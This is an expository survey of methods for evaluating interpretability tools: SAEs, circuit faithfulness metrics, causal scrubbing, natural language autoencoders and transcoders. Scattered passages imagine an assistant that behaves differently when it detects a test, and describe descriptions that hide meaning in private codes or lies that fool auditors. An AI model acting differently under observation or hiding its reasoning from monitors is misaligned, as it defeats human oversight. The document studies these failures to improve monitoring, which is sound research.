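In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. In the residual stream, the ratio stayed above two even when he changed a single position, so the gap did not come from errors accumulating across the text. He called the SAE errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model needs.

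Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but attributed much of it to the use of random directions as the comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of the stream, while real activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that the effect of a disturbance to an MLP's output could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. Lee and Heimersheim therefore built their random errors from the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The SAE errors no longer stood out against these, and at layer 6 the two had nearly the same effect, though the match was looser at some other layers.

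That shows that SAE errors are not peculiar, but it does not support reconstruction error as a measure. A random error falls mostly where the network barely responds, which is apparently not true of an SAE's error.

### Training on the output

One could train the SAE directly to preserve the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, froze the language model, spliced in the SAE during training, and replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs, while keeping the sparsity penalty. This objective does not reward the SAE for using dictionary entries to represent activation variance that doesn't affect the output.

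The table compares three of their SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they raise the loss by similar amounts. The model's own loss was 3.139.

| Trained to match | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the network's output, had fewer than half as many active entries as ordinary SAEs and gave about equally good final predictions. But they left the activations in all the later layers much further from the original ones. Unlike ordinary SAEs, they also learned quite different dictionaries when trained from different random starting points.

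For example, suppose a model declines a request whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1, where the first marks harmful requests and the second marks requests for private data. A harmful request gives $(2, 0)$. If an SAE reconstructs it as $(0, 2)$, the output is still right and the KL divergence is zero, but the model now declines for the wrong reason. The squared error of 8 would have ruled this reconstruction out. Matching the output allows any computation in the later layers that produces the same result, including computations the original model never performs.

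Braun and colleagues anticipated the problem and trained a third kind of SAE (last row of the table), which also has to reproduce the activations of the layers after the splice. It stayed nearly as close to the original path as an ordinary SAE, and its dictionary was stable between runs. The tradeoff is that it may again learn things that do not affect the output. Training either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) shortens this by training on activations first and adding the KL term only in a short final stage.

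An experiment by Lee and Heimersheim gives reason to doubt that end-to-end training finds more influential directions. They pushed activations along single dictionary directions from three kinds of SAE, and those from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the output least. The comparison may be unfair to that SAE, though, because it used SAEs with equal numbers of active entries.

One can even improve the score without changing the dictionary. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts the language model to work well with the reconstructions. According to a summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, this changes at most 3% of the parameters and matches the performance of end-to-end training with 130 times fewer backward passes through the language model. The result may be a useful model with a readable layer, but the better score adds no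 evidence about the original model, because the dictionary describes that model exactly as well as it did before.

### A bound that passes through the SAE

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a certification framework for SAE faithfulness. They first collect the pool of dictionary entries that become active on a calibration set. They then splice in reconstructions that use only this pool, and show that

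$$R(M) \;\le\; R(M_{\mathrm{SAE}}) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss on new text, and $R(M_{\mathrm{SAE}})$ is the spliced model's. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss when the SAE is spliced in without the restriction to the pool, $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs an entry outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range the loss can take. Mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess keeps that range finite. All three terms on the right can be estimated from held-out text, with a margin for sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. The final bound holds with a chosen probability.

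The quantity on the left is the original model's loss, which can be bounded more tightly by measuring it directly than by going through the SAE. For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, about 5,000 text sequences gave a direct bound of 5.6 bits per token and a bound through the SAE of 8.2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but they use the SAE to test whether it keeps enough of the model's predictive ability to give an informative bound. They count a bound as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 17.0 bits for this model. Their main results use a stricter bound that allows for every possible pool of the same size. This bound came to 16.5 bits.

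That bar is low in much the same way as the zero-ablation baseline. At layers 4 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, the bound could not have fallen below the bar with any amount of text. At layer 20, it did so with 450,000 sequences, even though splicing there raised the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits and the spliced model's most likely token matched the original's only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the two models' most likely tokens matched 67% of the time. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small.

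The term $\varepsilon$ is arguably more useful than the full bound. Together with its sampling margin, it limits how much splicing changes the loss on average, and at layer 30 $\varepsilon$ was measured at 0.9 bits. This limit applies only to text drawn from the same source as the sample, whereas a formal proof about a circuit could cover every input in a stated set. It also doesn't limit how often dictionary entries are mislabelled. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly restrict "faithfulness" to predictive behaviour, excluding the meaning and causal role of features.

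### Circuits for indirect objects

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out one behaviour. The best-studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Researchers still use the task, partly because they can compare new findings with the known circuit, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) did.

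The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that information to steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence. A third group, the name movers, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 for the full model.

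"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit of 26 heads by replacing the output of every other head, at each position in the text, with that head's average output over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes the information about which name. $F(C)$ is the average score when only circuit $C$ works normally, and $F(M)$ is the full model's score. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46 for the 26 heads, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

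A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two copies of the same procedure and needs only one, a circuit with one copy gets a perfect score. GPT-2 small turned out to have such spares. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the work. They therefore added a criterion of completeness, which requires

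$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Circuit and model must respond alike to the removal of the same parts. In the example with two copies, removing the first leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with a working spare.

There are too many subsets to check them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and certain heads that make the right answer less likely, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26 heads did, but it failed the completeness test much sooner. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it was the worse explanation.

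Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that occurs only once, then repeating both names should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result still supports a claim about the algorithm, which the 87% figure cannot do.

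### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways that seemed equally reasonable. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but had removed whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they filled the removed parts with activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every position in the text.

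The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. If the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both, then the circuit's average is 89% of the model's. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 400%, which average 225%. In the IOI data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands, and others had negative percentages.

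Other circuits show the same instability. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, for a circuit that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence in a small model. A circuit in a larger model scored 0.07.

Some of the disagreement comes from choosing the wrong test for the claim. A circuit made of connections should be tested by removing connections. But some of the disagreement has no correct resolution, because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because its weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions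 are the same for every input. Whether the connection belongs to the true circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.

For the refusing assistant, that choice could hide what a safety researcher is looking for. Suppose the assistant follows the test rule, and the researcher looks for a refusal circuit using only prompts from safety tests. The state that marks a test is then nearly the same across those prompts, so averaging over them leaves it in place. A circuit without the components that recognise tests could keep 100% of the model's performance, and the researcher would report that the model simply detects harm and declines.

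### Causal scrubbing

An explanation usually specifies both which parts of a network matter and what each part computes, which implies that many activations should be interchangeable. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test this. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of calculations and states which part of the network corresponds to each one. The algorithm then simultaneously makes every replacement the explanation permits and checks whether the model still performs well.

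Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether at least one of those two numbers is. Part C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant.

1. Pick a reference input, say $(5, 6, 7)$. The hypothesis implies that D's answer is yes.
2. Pick another random input for which D's answer should also be yes, such as $(8, 0, 4)$. If the hypothesis is right, D's activation for this input will serve just as well.
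3. Build that activation from further replacements. A may come from any input whose first number is above 3, and B from any input whose second number is not. C may come from any input at all.
4. Continue back to the input. A should need only the first number, so the numbers it supposedly ignores come from yet another random input, and the same goes for B.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and score the result against the correct answer for the original reference input.

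The scrubbed performance is the average over many runs. If it is close to the ordinary performance, the hypothesis passes the test. Redwood uses activations from real inputs because a claim that a part "doesn't matter" normally means that it carries no relevant information about this input. Setting the part to zero tests a different claim, that the network can do without it.

A plausible explanation can score poorly on this test. When Redwood applied it to an explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, the explanation accounted for only 35% of the model's performance, according to the reading notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*. It accounted for 86% after the researchers made changes that included revising which tokens the attention heads were supposed to compare.

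A hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. For example, an assistant that follows the test rule declines 50% of harmful requests when half are made in tests and half in ordinary use. A researcher then scrubs the hypothesis that the assistant's decision depends only on harm. Because all the requests are harmful, the hypothesis implies that the assistant's internal state on any one of them can replace its state on any other. After these replacements, the assistant declines half of the requests in tests and half of those in ordinary use, so the average is still 50%. If the researcher measures the refusal rate, the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing each scrubbed response with the original response to the same request would show that the hypothesis is false, since the two would agree only half the time.

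Cancellation can also occur within a single run. For example, one head might add 3 to the right name's lead, a second might add 1 and a third might subtract 1, while the hypothesis mentions only the first. Redwood's algorithm draws the activations of all the supposedly irrelevant inputs to a component from the same random example, so the second and third heads still cancel each other and the lead stays at 3. Scrubbing these two heads one at a time would reveal the mistake, because the lead would average 2 without information from the second head and 4 without information from the third. This arrangement is plausible, since GPT-2 small does have heads that push against the right name.

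### Learned and supervised dictionaries

The IOI circuit also lets researchers test SAEs against a dictionary whose entries have known meanings. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built such a dictionary from three attributes of each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. To get the vector for "the other name is Mary", they averaged a component's activations over all sentences where that was true and subtracted the average over all sentences. Adding the overall average to the three vectors that apply to a sentence gives a reconstruction of the component's activation on that sentence.

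The first test checked whether the reconstruction was sufficient by splicing it into the model and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The second test checked whether the reconstruction was necessary by removing it and giving the model only the average activation plus the remainder, the part that the dictionary had failed to capture. If the model could still do the task, the remainder must have contained the information needed for it.

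The supervised dictionary and standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Researchers normally train SAEs on general text, so this result is a reason not to treat a high average score as a guarantee for a particular behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues then tried to edit single attributes, for instance by replacing the entry for "John" with the one for "Mary". Each edit could remove only one entry and add only one. They counted an edit as accurate if the model's next token matched the one it produced when they patched in the activation from a real sentence with the new name, a measure closely related to interchange intervention accuracy. The standard SAEs had preserved the output well, but they did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary on these edits. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised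 dictionary, especially when the researchers chose entries by their effect on the activation rather than by their apparent meaning. An SAE with random, frozen directions did much worse.

A dictionary can preserve the model's output without allowing precise control of the model. With about 100,000 entries, for example, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every combination of two names and their order. One active entry would reconstruct each sentence's activation almost perfectly, and the model would still give the right answers. But changing "John" to "Mary" would mean replacing the whole activation, including the parts that should stay the same. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, so that a dictionary could not score well by overwriting everything.

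## Explanations in words, scored by reconstruction

When an SAE finishes training, someone still has to work out what each dictionary entry means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method that avoids this step by reconstructing activations from ordinary English. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it, but the description could still be false.

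### Training

The first model, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation where the embedding of one special token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. With $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the description, training minimises

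$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\,\big],$$

where every activation $h$ has first been rescaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by regression, since each description comes with the activation it should produce. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Those with lower reconstruction error receive higher rewards, and training makes them more likely.

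This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The text is readable because of two other parts of the procedure. The first is a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and described what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer and reconstructor then learned to convert activations into these summaries and back, which alone gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4. The second is a penalty during reinforcement learning if the verbalizer's writing moves too far from how it wrote after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went up. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

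### Anthropic's checks

To test whether descriptions became more informative during training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a grader to use them to answer questions, such as what kind of text the activation came from. Scores rose on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on the classification task. It had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide to which autoencoder is more informative when they describe different models.

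The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could in principle come to rely on signals that a human reader would miss, such as the order of the snippets or the choice between two synonyms. The researchers tested for these hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow over training. Shortening the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those edits also delete ordinary information.

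The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was processing. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

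A reconstructor that relied mainly on true claims could help filter out false ones. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated false ones. Both patterns were too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that the ordering reflects closeness to the right region of activation space, since a measure of truth would not rank a related falsehood above an unrelated one. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasons.

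Claims of that kind are the ones that matter for the chemical plant assistant. Suppose the verbalizer describes its activation as "a request to delete alarm records, which the model declines because it is harmful". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone. Replacing the reason with "because this is a test" would affect the score only by changing the reconstruction, whichever rule the assistant was following.

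An intervention can test such a description more directly. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. This is good evidence that the edited words correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme. That evidence comes from the steering, and the FVE would have been the same without it.

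### A warm start on false statements

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that separates reconstruction from accuracy more sharply. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one autoencoder, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

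Zhang and Turner then had another Claude model score the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim plausible if it is accurate about the text, which differs from how Jacovi and Goldberg use the word.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
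| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one produced about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. Even in the normal autoencoder, plausibility fell by almost two thirds while reconstruction improved. Nobody could have told from the two FVE scores alone that one set of descriptions was almost entirely false.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a little true information is enough to recover much of the activation. Even when told to write nonsense, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Deleting the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs has little effect. An autoencoder whose warm start used only final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

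The false claims may also work as a code. If textile workshops regularly lead to claims about Portuguese villages, and recipes to claims about dogs, the reconstructor can learn to infer the real subject from the false one. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

Some errors in the warm start did disappear. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary from Claude with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When they instead asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. This is reassuring about irrelevant opinions that Claude might introduce, since descriptions have a length limit and a sentence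 that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. However, training may keep a false claim that varies with the activation, because such a claim can improve the reconstruction.

The experiment covered one small, dated model and used 20,000 training documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Larger models may do better. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% about details. Its claims were far more accurate than those of either Qwen autoencoder, but it reconstructed activations less well, with an FVE of only 0.61.

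### Whether false claims increase

The fall from 21% to 7.6% conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the false-claim rate stays flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and also found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index measures writing defects, so the correlations partly reflect worse prose. Unsupported content itself grew by up to 11 percentage points.

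It is not clear why the Claude autoencoders behaved differently. The models, training data and judges all differed, and Lek and colleagues counted a claim against the verbalizer even if the text merely failed to support it. By that standard, between 76% and 93% of the claims in descriptions from the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge shown only the descriptions could pick the real continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

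### Swapping the meanings of words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that exchanges every possible text for another, with no two texts becoming the same. Suppose the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses it before doing anything else. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

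The reconstructions don't change, so neither does any score computed from them. If $\sigma$ swaps "the model thinks this is a test" with "the model thinks this is ordinary use", a safety researcher will draw the wrong conclusion each time, while the FVE stays at, say, 0.75.

Training is unlikely to produce such a clean reversal, because the warm start and the penalty both favour ordinary English. The proof also does not rule out a correlation between FVE and accuracy among autoencoders that people actually train. But establishing one requires checking the descriptions, and the experiments on Qwen show that the correlation does not always hold.

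Anthropic's paraphrase and translation tests would not detect this kind of code either, because paraphrasing and translation preserve the claims that carry it. If a reconstructor had learned to interpret claims about Portuguese fishing villages as claims about textile workshops, it could do the same with a French translation. The tests are still good evidence against codes in spelling, word order or style.

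Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of the second kind in a toy setting. He trained small autoencoders on templated stories, so the true facts were known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false details. Some of the meaning was evidently private to the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 for the facts that carried codes, while true claims kept their effect.

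Denamganaï made a similar swap between released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, another open model. Qwen's descriptions worked as well with Gemma's reconstructor as with their own, so there was no sign of a private code. Gemma's descriptions worked somewhat better with their own reconstructor, at least before Denamganaï paraphrased the statements compared with them. Swapping reconstructors is therefore a useful addition to Anthropic's tests.

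### Gist and detail

Most false details in one released autoencoder's descriptions may be filler rather than a code used for reconstruction. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of Qwen's activations and changed each to a false alternative, keeping the rest of the description the same. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstructions held up when he paraphrased the descriptions and failed when he masked the content words, as expected if they depended on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist. Where an activation doesn't contain a name, the verbalizer can make one up with almost no effect on the reconstruction.

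A description can therefore be good enough for a reader to recognise a conversation and still be unreliable about what happened in it. Denamganaï measured both with 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as turning a question about trademarks into one about copyright. Readers ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. Denamganaï scored them on a scale where 0% was the result with a shuffled, irrelevant description and 100% was a perfect ranking.

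When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's descriptions scored between 58% and 74%. When the alternatives were the altered accounts, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the same model reading the transcripts scored between 92% and 100%. If a reader given irrelevant evidence would prefer the true account 60% of the time, a score of 12% means the descriptions raise that to only about 65%. The verbalizer may not have caused all of the loss, since the activation may have lacked some of the details. An operator relying on the description would face the same uncertainty either way.

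### Rewarding something else

One response is to change the reward. Lek and colleagues point out that squared error can ignore useful, true information. Because activations and reconstructions have length 1, the best average error available from a description $z$ is

$$\min_{\|u\|_2 = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|h-u\|_2^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\big\|_2.$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Correctly describing it as lying on the horizontal axis rules out half the possibilities. But the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer's score does not improve.

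Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove it. A noisy version of $(1,0)$ may be about as close to $(0,1)$ as to $(1,0)$, but a description saying that the activation is horizontal lets the reconstructor choose correctly. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

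| Model | Anthropic's release | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in informativeness, but well over half of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward, like the original one, does not check claims against the text.

The blog post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* adds such a check. On one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rewarding names that occur in the text reduced false names while preserving the information used for reconstruction. The check looks only for exact matches, so it does not test whether a description says anything true about a name it gets right. But the result fits Denamganaï's argument well, since accuracy improved without a corresponding change in reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language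 Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced false claims, with extensions such as drawing on several layers and positions at once. All of its evaluations improved early in training, but longer training could make performance worse on some of the auditing tasks.

Dingeto instead trains the model to keep chosen facts readable by a simple probe, so that an auditor can compare the description with the probe's answer. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, an adversary added lies to descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, and avoided about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and a finished model needs further training before it can be used.

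Checking a description against the transcript can reveal an invented name, but often not an invented reason. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether readers could tell from the descriptions if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. For both Qwen and Gemma, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence.

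## Substitute components that reach the same result another way

An SAE describes a state the network has already computed. If its dictionary is badly chosen, the description may be awkward, but a researcher can still use it to read what the activation contains. In 2024 researchers began training sparse networks to predict a layer's output from its input, so that they could stand in for the layer's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) argues that the field underrated this change. A substitute can be readable, and accurate on ordinary text, while reaching its answers by a method the network doesn't use. The two methods may disagree on unusual text, so an explanation based on the substitute could predict the wrong behaviour there.

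### Transcoders and the replacement model

Sparse networks of this kind are called transcoders. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, but a different target. If $x$ is the input to an MLP and $y$ is the MLP's output, the transcoder computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a,$$

and training minimises $\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. Each entry of $a$ is a unit with one input direction and one output direction. To see how strongly one unit pushes another in a later layer, a researcher can take the dot product of the first unit's output direction with the second unit's input direction. The original MLPs allow no such shortcut, because their nonlinear functions lie in between.

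*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A transcoder with 10 million units, trained on an 18-layer research model, had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% and an average of 88 active units per token. Another with 30 million units, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active units per token.

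Substituting the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Errors also build up because a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next.

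To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the exact error the transcoder made at each layer and position, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly. This match is no evidence for the transcoder, because the error terms would make up any shortfall, even if the transcoder always predicted zero. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the two models behave identically only on the given input, since the error terms are specific to it.

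### Attribution graphs and their scores

An attribution graph shows how the parts of a local replacement model influence one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the active units, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from unit $s$ to unit $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to $t$. In a joint review from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In the small model Gemma-2-2B, units for Texas became active and activated units that promote "Austin", but there were also direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

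Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged across nodes, with more weight on those that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence along paths from the token embeddings to the output that passes through no error node.

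Suppose three steps lead from a token to the output, and error nodes supply 20% of the influence at each step. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer transcoders' longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

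But a shorter path may differ from the one the network uses. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the per-layer graph contained a chain of units for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph collapsed this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work through such a chain, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful despite its higher scores.

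*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) classifies both scores as measures of sufficiency and treats interventions on edges as a separate test. Error nodes lower the scores, but units that perform the wrong function don't. The scores can also diverge from other measures of quality. In *Cross-Layer TopK*'s comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, apparently because it had 452 active units per token, while the leading design had a budget of 360. Lindsey and colleagues found that further end-to-end training brought the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's without improving the replacement score.

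Researchers can at least use error nodes to see where an explanation is missing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see units related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

### Perturbing the original model

The graph describes the substitute, so Ameisen and colleagues check the graph by intervening on the original model. On the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the units for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 changed it to 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, which supports the claim that the model handles the last digit separately.

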